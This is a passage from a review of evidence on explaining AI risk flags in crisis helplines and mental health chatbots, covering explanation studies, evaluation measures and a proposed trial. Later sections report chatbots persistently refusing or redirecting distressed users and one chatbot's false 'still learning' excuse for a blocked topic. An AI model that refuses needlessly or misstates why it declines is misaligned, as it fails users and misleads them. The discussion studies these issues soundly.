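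Both successful designs gave clinicians something to compare. One set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases and raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. These studies had only 10 and 16 participants, but they lend some support to showing counsellors the evidence on both sides.

### Explanations in words

A doctor looking at a heatmap has to work out what a coloured patch means. Written explanations from a language model might be easier to use, but two experiments in 2026 had opposite results on whether they help.

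In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) paid 320 people online to make predictions with help from GPT-4o. Half judged whether someone earned more than a certain amount, based on details such as age, education and marital status. The other half judged whether a pupil would pass a class. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

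More persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more often or decide less accurately, although the researchers had expected both. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase with mildly persuasive ones fell just short of significance. The effect tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people did not find them convincing.

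The invented helpline trial has the same pattern of more agreement but no more accuracy. Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

People also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more, mainly with the extremely persuasive explanations. Timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the real delay was longer than the measured one. The delay would matter far more to a dispatcher than to someone guessing a stranger's income.

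By contrast, explanations helped a great deal in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each student received one of four kinds of help.

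| What students saw | Followed right advice | Overcame wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations made students better at accepting its right answers and replacing its wrong ones, so their reliance on it became more appropriate. The students also scored higher than the AI, which got 60%, but they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

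The gain is large, but the experiment had only ten questions and 20 students in each group. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the students with explanations did better than they would have alone. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for overcoming wrong advice, which may be a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues did not find the same benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Among 100 students, those without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities to the answer made no significant difference.

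In a smaller experiment, 27 students were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. A helpline that judged explanations only by how confident its counsellors felt could therefore mistake a useless explanation for a helpful one.

### Readers without medical training

Most people who receive a crisis alert about a friend have no training in assessing risk. The closest evidence on untrained readers is from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), in which 4,302 online workers judged whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some workers saw an AI prediction, and some also saw the words it was based on, such as "normal" and "clear". About one in six worked in health care, so some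 were already familiar with medical language.

Genc and colleagues collected the answers in 2019 and scored the majority verdict of three readers on each sentence. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.5. They helped mainly with sentences that readers without AI had got wrong. When the AI was right about such a sentence, accuracy was 88.9% with an explanation and 76.4% without. When the AI was wrong too, accuracy was 50% with an explanation and 25% without.

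Genc and colleagues suggest that explaining a wrong prediction could lead people to the right answer because some explanations cited words with no obvious connection to disease, such as "left" or "canal", which made readers suspicious enough to think again. The clinicians who saw heatmaps of bones had a similar warning but did not clearly benefit from it. Perhaps a plainly irrelevant word is easier to notice than a coloured patch in the wrong part of an X-ray.

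The study leaves some doubt about when explanations help. Its abstract reports a larger benefit when the AI was more confident, but its results table shows a significant benefit only when the AI was less confident. The majority verdicts are also a poor match for crisis work, where a worried brother has to interpret an alert by himself, probably while upset.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

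Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Their example is a maze. If the AI's answer is only that there is a way through, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

A person who can check answers may benefit even from a bad AI. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, the person recognises every right answer, and otherwise solves the problem alone with probability *h*. Their combined accuracy is then

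$$p + (1-p)h$$

If an AI is right 10% of the time and a person is right 80% of the time, this comes to 82%, which is higher than either alone.

Fok and Weld compared 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier research. They judged that people could check the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the gain also appeared without explanations.

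The later experiments mostly fit the same pattern.

| Task | What the reader could check | Effect of explanations on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income or school result (Marusich and colleagues) | Hardly anything, since the details did not settle the answer | None detected |
| Type of brain tumour (Jin and colleagues) | Where the AI had looked, but not the type of tumour | None detected |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | Whether a rule stated in words fitted the pictures, with some effort | None detected |
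| Radiology sentences (Genc and colleagues) | Whether the words supported the verdict | Moderate gain |
| Logical reasoning (Cohen and colleagues) | Whether the conclusion followed from the text | Large gain |

However, researchers can easily decide that a task was checkable once they know that explanations helped. Fok and Weld classed logical reasoning questions with written explanations, used in earlier research, as impossible to check. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that same research. The large gain in the law school experiment is therefore evidence against Fok and Weld's hypothesis, by their own classification.

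They could reply that ChatGPT-5's explanations were clearer than the older ones and made the answers checkable for the first time. This is plausible because students who saw the experts' explanations of the same questions did much worse. But if so, checkability depends on the explanation as well as the task, and researchers need to measure it before they look at the results. They could time how long people take to confirm or refute an answer with each explanation, then predict which explanations will help.

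Fok and Weld make one prediction of this kend, about an AI that picks the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help people judge the AI's choice, but that drawing only the route to the chosen exit would not, because people could not compare it with the others. Their paper does not test this, but a fair test would be easy to run.

Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. That fits Leila's case, since she could sensibly call the helpline regardless of what actually led the chatbot to give her the number.

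### Whether anyone can check a crisis decision

A crisis decision combines claims of several kinds, and an explanation can help people check only some of them.

A person's written messages are the easiest thing to check. For example, a counsellor who reads a flagged sentence in context may find that it is a song lyric.

The counsellor often has to ask the person what they meant and how they are now. The explanation helps the counsellor decide what to ask, but the evidence comes from the person's answer, which may be incomplete or untrue.

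A prediction about what someone will do can't be checked when it is made. Fok and Weld make this point about predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which depends partly on circumstances that the data don't show. Participants in the hotline experiment faced the same problem when they had to judge whether a man in distress would turn violent. Adam and colleagues could measure whether participants treated the men equally, but not which decisions were right, because the calls were fictitious and had no outcomes.

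In real crisis work, if a counsellor reaches Ruth quickly and she is safe in the morning, nobody can tell whether she would have been safe without help. The helpline could therefore mistake a successful intervention for a false alarm, and a counsellor who sees many such cases may learn to distrust flags that were right.

An explanation of a risk score cannot settle every disagreement about how to respond, because the choice involves values as well as facts. Two counsellors could agree about how likely a man is to become violent and still disagree about whether the risk justifies sending the police, who may put him in danger.

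Clinicians seem to recognise some of these limits. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a system that suggests which treatment a patient needs. The psychologists liked seeing the evidence for and against each suggestion and how uncertain the system was. But they would trust it only for low-risk work, and only with safeguards such as a separate flag for suicide risk. One example of low-risk work was screening patients before an interview, where the psychologist will soon be able to ask the patient directly. The interviews measured trust, not the quality of decisions.

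Finding an error in an AI's explanation often doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. Similarly, a counsellor who finds that the flagged sentence is a song lyric knows that the software's reason was wrong, but not whether the writer is safe. She needs to read the rest of the conversation or ask the writer.

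The problem is worse when software rates someone as low risk, because a single passage can suggest danger but can't show that there is none. If the helpline attached a reassuring explanation to a low score, the counsellor would have a reason to move on to the next person and no quick way to check whether the reassurance was justified.

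## How to measure usefulness to people who are not experts

A helpline that adds explanations to its messages needs a way to tell whether the explanations help callers. It could ask callers whether they liked the explanation, test whether they understood it, observe what they did next, or find out how they were a month later. These measures often give conflicting results, and many researchers who develop explanation methods use none of them.

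Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested a test on people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported one.

The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which tested their methods on users. They reply that even a tenfold error in their search would raise the share only to 7%. Some of the tests were also poor. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and some researchers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

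### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Ratings measure how an explanation feels to the reader. This matters in crisis work, because someone who finds a message cold may stop writing. But people also give good ratings to explanations that contain no information.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for various people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice problem, a third of the participants read an informative explanation, a third read an empty one that added nothing new, and the rest read none. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help. Those who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, yet the two groups were equally satisfied. (The informative group's errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who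 had read no explanation, though it did earn significantly higher bonuses for accuracy.)

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern with chess puzzles. An empty explanation might be "This move is the most advantageous", and an informative one "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People who read empty explanations had the highest average score during practice, when the computer recommended moves, but their average fell by 21% once they had to play without it. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one received no explanations.

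A helpline could easily write an empty explanation by accident, such as "We put you in this place because it is the right place for you." If it compared that message only with no message, and only by asking callers how they felt, it might never notice that the explanation was empty.

Another weakness of trust ratings is that someone can trust a system highly and follow its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance itself. Twenty of them used novices, so researchers can recruit ordinary people for such studies. Seven studies found that explanations or other interventions made people's reliance more appropriate, five found that they made it less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

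### Counsellors' ratings of suicide-risk explanations

Munz, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support*, used ratings to evaluate explanations for hotline counsellors. They worked with thousands of Hebrew hotline chats and with English posts from Reddit. Their explanations have two layers:

1. The first highlights the messages that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. Four attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, each rank the person's messages, and a voting rule combines the rankings.
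2. The second uses a language model to match those messages to categories in a list of psychological risk factors for suicide.

The combined ranking beat the alternatives on computer tests of how well the highlighted messages accounted for the prediction. The language model also brought the categories closer to those that experts had assigned. Counsellors in the study found the explanations more helpful and easier to understand when the categories were added, with no increase in mental effort. The paper's abstract does not give the size of these effects or the number of counsellors.

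The result is encouraging, since counsellors will probably ignore an explanation they find confusing. But ratings don't measure whether the explanations help counsellors spot a false alarm sooner, reply better or reach the right caller first. They also can't show that an explanation is faithful, because a label such as "hopelessness" may fit a message that the classifier flagged for another reason. And the counsellors were judging explanations meant for them, so their ratings are weak evidence of what a caller could use.

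*CHiRPE* (2026) relies on similar evidence. In that study, 28 clinical experts strongly preferred a new format for explaining predictions of psychosis risk, especially when it combined graphs with text summaries. Experts can also find errors in explanations. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* reports that clinical experts found faulty logic and factual errors in a language model's explanations, including some that read well. A brother who receives an alert without the conversation could not have found those errors.

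### Predicting what the system will do

A researcher can also ask people to predict the system's next decision. This tests whether they have learned how it behaves, which is useful to a supervisor who has to anticipate its mistakes. It matters less to a caller, who rarely needs to guess how the software would score someone else.

Being able to predict an AI's answers doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments using pictures of 24 plates of food. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In another, 102 people made that judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.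 The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Share preferring this explanation after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share preferring this explanation after deciding | 37% | 63% |

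The results of the prediction task did not indicate that one explanation would protect people better from the AI's mistakes. People who had made real decisions preferred the list of ingredients, which protected them less. Those who had only made predictions happened to prefer the better explanation, but nobody could have known it was better without running the second experiment.

Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so the gap between 63% and 48% comes from fairly few answers. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

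The researchers suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it when making a decision. In a small follow-up that supports this, eleven people made real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as the people who had only predicted did. Talking had probably made them read more carefully. A helpline that tests a draft message by asking volunteers to talk it through in a quiet room may therefore be testing it on unusually attentive readers.

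### Performance on a substitute task

Researchers test explanations on pension problems, chess puzzles and plates of food as substitutes for decisions they care about more. These tasks have correct answers, and a wrong answer harms nobody. They can show that an explanation is able to help someone, but the benefit may not carry over to another task.

*Graphionale* (2026) compared language models' reasons written as text with the same kind of reasons shown as a graph. On verbal reasoning problems, graphs reduced people's excessive trust in the AI and helped them correct its errors, but people found the graphs less satisfying and harder to use. On visual puzzles, graphs made people worse at judging when to trust the AI, but people found them more satisfying and more helpful. A developer who tested graphs on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. On both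 tasks, a developer who chose the format people found more satisfying would have chosen the worse one.

A substitute task is more convincing when it resembles the real one in important ways. Volunteers testing a crisis alert should read it on a phone, alone, with little time, and then decide what to do about a particular person.

### The quality of real decisions

Measuring real decisions comes closer to what a helpline wants to know, but the result depends on which conditions are compared. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses in 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. A panel of specialists set the reference doses.

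The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without the AI, 1.01 when they saw its recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The abstract reports that explainable assistance significantly improved junior clinicians' accuracy, but the comparison is with no AI at all. For the whole group, adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the dose alone. The clinicians' confidence still rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. Some of the improvement may have come from familiarity, because the clinicians were seeing each case for the third time when they got the explanation, though at least a week separated the rounds.

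A measure of usefulness can improve because callers were misled. Suppose a helpline counts how many people stay in the queue until a counsellor answers. A false promise of a two-minute wait might raise that number, at least until callers learned not to believe it. The helpline would also need to compare the promised waits with the actual ones.

### Later wellbeing

How a caller is doing weeks later matters most to the caller and to the helpline. Measuring it also shows whether any relief lasted, which a measurement at the end of the call can't do. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) recounts an early American study in which callers rated their own state at the beginning and end of a call. Their hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die all fell significantly during the call. In the following weeks, hopelessness and pain kept falling but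 intent to die did not, and 43.2% of callers reported that suicidal thoughts had come back.

Wellbeing is a poor guide to the effect of one short message. People tend to call when they feel at their worst, so many would feel somewhat better a month later anyway. They may also have started treatment, made up with a partner or lost a job. If a helpline introduced explanations in March and its callers were doing better in April, it could not tell whether the explanations had helped without a randomly chosen comparison group. People who answer a follow-up survey may also be doing better than those who don't.

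### Testing one explanation or several

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that people's judgements of explanations depend on whether they have others to compare. They invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or had frozen a bank account, and wrote explanations in four styles:

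- how much each fact about the person had counted for or against them;
- how much a fact would have to change to alter the result;
- a similar past case;
- statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

In the first online experiment, 325 people each saw explanations in a single style, or no explanation. The style mostly made no significant difference to whether they thought the decision was fair or deserved. In the second, 65 people saw the same fictional applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style of explanation. This time there were clear differences, with people judging decisions explained by a similar past case to be less fair than those explained by what would have to change for a different outcome.

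Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case. A caller to a helpline normally receives only one message. If a helpline shows volunteers four drafts side by side, they may therefore strongly prefer one that makes no difference when it is sent to callers. Comparing drafts side by side is still a good way to find out what people dislike about them, but the final test should show each person only one.

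The cases were imaginary, and participants judged what had happened to somebody else. A person who has just learned that software flagged them may react much more strongly to the wording, even without another version to compare it with.

### Shuffling the explanation

He and colleagues also used a control that many studies lack. In ten cases, they replaced the real explanation with a false one by shuffling which facts went with which effects on the dose. Specialists checked that no item in the false explanations was medically plausible. The clinicians did not know about the change.

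Shuffling the explanations reduced their benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior doctors. The clinicians were evidently reading what the explanations said, not just feeling reassured by having one. If the shuffled explanations had worked as well as the real ones, the content could not have been responsible for the benefit.

The result is less informative about faithfulness. The false explanations contradicted medical knowledge, so they were implausible as well as unfaithful, and either flaw could have caused the harm. The benefit score also combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading nonsense may have lowered the score. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, researchers would need false explanations that readers find as plausible as the true ones.

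### Why crisis services are harder to study

People in crisis are the hardest to enrol in a study, though their reactions matter most. Someone in acute danger may be unable to give meaningful consent, and a long consent form could delay help. Calm volunteers are easier to recruit, but they may not read a message as a distressed person would. Pendse and colleagues warn that extra information can make a chatbot's answer seem more valid and so lead users to check it less. An explanation that prompts a calm volunteer to question the answer might lead someone who is frightened and alone to accept it.

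Serious outcomes are also rare in any one study, although *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths* (2026) reports more than 720,000 deaths by suicide worldwide each year. Researchers can't solve this problem by enrolling only people who will come to harm, because nobody can identify them accurately enough. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 365 studies in which predictions of suicidal thoughts and behaviour were only slightly better than chance.

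Finally, a study that measures only distress can make a false explanation look more useful than a true one. A caller might feel comforted to read that a counsellor had seen her message and was worried about her, when only software had read it. Another might be upset to learn, correctly, that her message resembled those of people who had been in great danger.

### Whether a false explanation can count as a success

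Some researchers would judge an explanation only by how much it improves a decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding, and that researchers should ask how much an explanation could improve performance on a concrete task. The argument has merit, because a language model with no information about the classifier could list the worrying passages in Ruth's message, and the list might help a counsellor even if it did not describe why the software flagged her.

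Herrewijnen and colleagues, by contrast, hold that actionability should complement faithfulness and cannot replace it. They argue that in high-stakes settings, a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead people more than no explanation would. In an experiment cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A misleading explanation may help many readers while hiding a fault that harms others.

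The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a false explanation can often be corrected without losing the part that helps. The helpline can truthfully list the worrying passages as long as it doesn't claim that they caused the flag. Likewise, the comforting message could truthfully say that a counsellor will read what the caller wrote and wants to hear from her.

It therefore seems right to count a message as a success when it helps people, but to require any claim it makes about the system to be true. This requirement would be hardest to defend if a false claim helped people more than any true message could. Even then, a helpline would risk losing callers' trust when they found out, and it needs that trust to help them. A trial could investigate whether such cases exist.

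### A test that a helpline could run

The first stage should involve adults who are not in crisis, including some who have had suicidal thoughts in the past and feel able to take part. Each volunteer reads a description of an imaginary person and a message that person has sent. In half the cases the person is in danger, and in the other half the person is safe but the software has misread them. One volunteer might play a student who is stressed but safe and has written, "My supervisor hates chapter three. I can't do this any more and it's due Friday."

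The volunteer then reads one of four replies and can add a sentence to clarify the message.

| Group | What the volunteer reads |
|---|---|
| No explanation | A counsellor will join you soon. You can add something while you wait. |
| Notice only | The same, plus: Our software has flagged your message. |
| True explanation | The notice, plus: The words "can't do this any more" raised the score most. |
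| Shuffled explanation | The notice, plus: The words "due Friday" raised the score most. |

Before the test, the helpline would rerun the classifier without each phrase to check that the true explanation is accurate and the shuffled one is false. It would also ask other people how convincing they find each explanation, and use only pairs they rate about equally.

A counsellor reads the original message and the added sentence without knowing which reply the volunteer saw, then judges whether the writer is in danger. The main outcome is how often the counsellor is right, which the helpline can check because it wrote the descriptions. The helpline should also record how distressed volunteers feel before and after, whether they know what will happen next, and how satisfied they are.

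If notice alone works better than no explanation, knowing about the flag helps people clarify what they meant. If the true explanation works better than notice alone, giving the reason also helps. If the true and shuffled explanations work equally well, quoting any phrase may be enough to prompt a useful clarification, and the helpline should not attribute the benefit to the accuracy of its explanation.

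Volunteers would agree beforehand that some messages might be inaccurate, and would learn afterwards which ones were. They could stop at any time, and a counsellor would be available to anyone who became upset.

The second stage would take place on the live helpline. It would leave out the shuffled explanation, because nobody in danger should receive a statement known to be false. The trial would not change any caller's place in the queue, and every caller would receive the same emergency information. If the law requires notice, the trial would have to drop the group that receives none. An independent committee would watch for signs of harm and could stop the trial early. Counsellors would wait until a caller was calm enough to decide before asking for permission to follow up.

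The number of people needed depends mostly on the outcome. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *n* is the number of people in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. With invented but reasonable figures, the results are:

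| Outcome | Notice only | True explanation | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor judges the case correctly | 60% | 70% | 354 |
| Caller leaves the queue before an answer | 20% | 17% | 2,626 |
| Serious harm within a month | 0.2% | 0.15% | About 110,000 |

With four groups, the first stage would need 1,416 volunteers. If the helpline wanted to draw firm conclusions from three separate comparisons, it would need stronger evidence for each, which would raise the total to about 1,900. It would also need to recruit extra people to replace dropouts.

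The last row assumes that a short explanation prevents a quarter of serious harm, which is surely too optimistic. If it prevented a tenth, each group would need about 744,000 people. A helpline should still record and investigate every serious incident, but it will have to judge its explanations by outcomes common enough to measure.

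## Explaining the rules before a crisis

An operator can tell people what its system will do, when, and why, before the system makes any decision about them. People can then read the rules while they are calm and perhaps choose some of them. Explaining the rules in advance also avoids much of the technical difficulty of explanation, because the operator describes its own policy and doesn't have to reconstruct what happened inside a classifier.

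Pendse and colleagues have developed a proposal of this kind for chatbots, drawing partly on studies of people who encountered a safeguard they hadn't been told about.

### Meeting a safeguard without warning

*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) is based on interviews with 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most thought the chatbots had helped them, but a majority said that safeguards had disrupted what otherwise felt like a safe place. Li, 18, compared a refusal at an emotional moment to losing "your last chance to talk to people". Anna, 24, told a chatbot that she was depressed, and it kept referring her to a professional even after she explained that she had called a crisis line and it hadn't helped. When a chatbot flagged one of A.D.'s messages without giving a reason, he began to censor himself.

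Some users interviewed for *The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024) felt unexpectedly rejected when a chatbot would not discuss a stigmatised topic. None of them had started using chatbots for mental health support. Some had wanted help with programming and others were curious, so a notice about the chatbot's limits as a source of support would have seemed irrelevant when they signed up.

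*I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts from ChatGPT's first year. Users complained that its answers about mental health had become more general and restricted, and some looked for ways round the restrictions. Perhaps fewer would have tried this if they had known what the restrictions were for, but the posts can't show that.

These accounts come from the early years of chatbots, and the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed were volunteers with mostly milder conditions. More recently, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States for *Beyond the Single Turn*, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Users described similar reactions to refusals. One felt ashamed, another betrayed, and a third felt he was losing a friend. The third later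 decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner.

The survey results may reflect the same change of view. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), participants rated the short-term effect of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. They were mostly judging scenarios taken from online complaints, so the ratings don't show how often refusals hurt people.

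One woman preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject because she could at least tell that a safeguard had been triggered. She also liked a line from the companion chatbot Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This is kinder than suggesting the user said something inappropriate, but it is false if the company deliberately blocked the topic. "I can't discuss this here, but you did nothing wrong by bringing it up" would be true and just as kind.

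### Why Pendse and colleagues prefer "interpretability"

Pendse and colleagues call their approach reflective interpretability. They avoid the word "explanation" because they think explaining people's distress to them makes those people passive recipients of an authority's knowledge. Therapists more often help people interpret their own experience. In cognitive therapy, for example, someone may learn to see a situation in a less upsetting way. In narrative therapy, they may fit painful events into a different story about their life.

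They want users to understand how a chatbot produced its replies, to know its fixed limits and what triggers them, and to reflect on the replies in ways that serve their long-term wellbeing. They base this on informed consent in therapy, which they describe as a continuing conversation about the client's needs and the limits of the help available.

The case against "explanation" is convincing for explanations of people but much weaker for explanations of systems. Leila knows better than any chatbot why she can't face her dissertation, but she can't work out by reflection why software flagged her message, so someone has to tell her. Reflective interpretability therefore still needs explanations of the system, even under another name.

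### The four parts of the proposal

Pendse and colleagues take each part of their proposal from an existing practice in mental health care. The messages below are invented examples of what Leila might see.

| Part | Where it comes from | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| Role induction | Psychotherapy | I'm an AI program, not a counsellor. I can listen and help you find someone to talk to. If you mention suicide, I'll give you a crisis line, and trained staff may read our conversation. What would help most right now? |
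| Advance directive | Crisis intervention | How might I notice that you're getting worse? What should I do then, and is there anyone I should suggest you talk to? |
| Intervention titration | Psychiatry | I've mostly been suggesting things to try. Is that helping, or should I just listen? Either way, I'll still give you a crisis line if you mention suicide. |
| Recourse | Health insurance | You reported that our filter cut off your chat on Tuesday. A member of staff has read it. The filter reacted to a line you quoted from a novel. You can ask for an independent review. |

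**Role induction** is a therapist's practice of explaining at the start what she can and can't do. A chatbot would do this when it detected a conversation turning to mental health or broad philosophical questions, then store the user's answer as a standing instruction. This timing suits people who came for help with programming. But if the chatbot doesn't recognise the change of subject, a person in distress gets no explanation. Others may get it when they are already too upset to take it in. A short version at sign-up would reach some of these people.

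The message also has to describe the whole service. If Leila's chatbot said only that it was there to listen, she would not know that other software was checking her messages or that staff might read them.

**An advance directive** is a document in which someone says how they want others to treat them in a future crisis. Trusted Contact lets users make one such decision in advance. Pendse and colleagues would invite users to record much more, including their signs of crisis, what helps, and who they are close to. They call these directives "prosocial" because the chatbot would also use them to encourage contact with other people and discourage dependence on itself.

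A directive can make a later explanation simple. The chatbot might tell Leila, "You asked me in March to suggest ringing your sister if you were writing to me at four in the morning." She could check this against what she wrote, and the operator could check that her instruction had triggered the suggestion.

However, the instruction may be out of date by the time Leila needs it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 Americans who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. In about 40% of cases, trouble with another person had triggered the crisis. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the trouble was with him. If Leila has just quarrelled with her sister, suggesting a call could make things worse, so the chatbot should first ask whether her sister is still the right person to call.

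**Intervention titration** is named after how a psychiatrist adjusts a drug dose as the patient reports how it is working. The chatbot would ask which kinds of support helped, and could show how the conversation might have gone under a different type of therapy. Pendse and colleagues describe a user outside the United States who felt as if the chatbot were someone in California, and this approach might have suited that user.

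A response can feel helpful without helping. One Reddit user quoted by Jung and colleagues found that their most exhausting therapy sessions were among the most useful, and worried that ChatGPT was only telling them what they wanted to hear. User feedback should therefore change the chatbot's tone and methods but not its safety rules, which Pendse and colleagues would also keep fixed.

**Recourse** would be a staffed complaints service, which Allan Brooks lacked when he tried to report ChatGPT. The sample reply to Leila is an after-the-fact explanation, so staff should check it before they send it.

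Pendse and colleagues have not tested the four parts on users. They suggest measuring whether such features increase people's sense of agency and whether people are still willing to use the service.

### Rules stable enough to announce

An operator can announce a rule only if its chatbot follows it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times.

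Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after it was refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash was still doing so after an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

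A chatbot can be persistent without giving good care. When the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies urging outside help included a question about what was stopping the person from seeking it.

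Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions that companies may add to their apps, so the apps may behave differently. But the results suggest that someone who has learned how one version responds could easily be wrong about the next. An operator that wants to explain its rules in advance would have to choose a rule, test whether each new version follows it, and update the notice if it doesn't. Publishing a protocol, as California requires, is not enough if the only rule in it is that the chatbot refers people to a crisis line, since that would be true of all 17 models.

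### What therapists and hotlines disclose

One therapist told Tang and colleagues that she warns all her patients that she has to act if they say something that makes her very concerned they will kill themselves. Her patients therefore know this limit on confidentiality before deciding what to tell her. Another professional wanted chatbots to carry something like a medicine label that lists signs the tool might have stopped helping and started doing harm.

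Crisis hotlines do not always explain their rules in advance. Centres on 988, the national crisis line in the United States, must start an emergency response for anyone they judge to be at imminent risk, with or without that person's consent. *The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a report from Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for trans people, criticises 988 for advertising itself as private and confidential without mentioning this. Several of the 26 people interviewed for the report had not known, when they called a hotline, that the call could bring the police.

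According to 988, fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Leigh and colleagues think the true figure is much higher. They cite 2022 data in which crisis centres sent police after an average of 3.6% of calls in 21 states and mobile crisis teams after 16.9% in 25 states. But those data include centres outside the 988 network, and some callers presumably wanted a crisis team to come, so the data don't prove 988's figure wrong. The stronger complaint is that neither set of figures shows how often help arrived without consent. The researchers requested that number under freedom of information law but did not get it.

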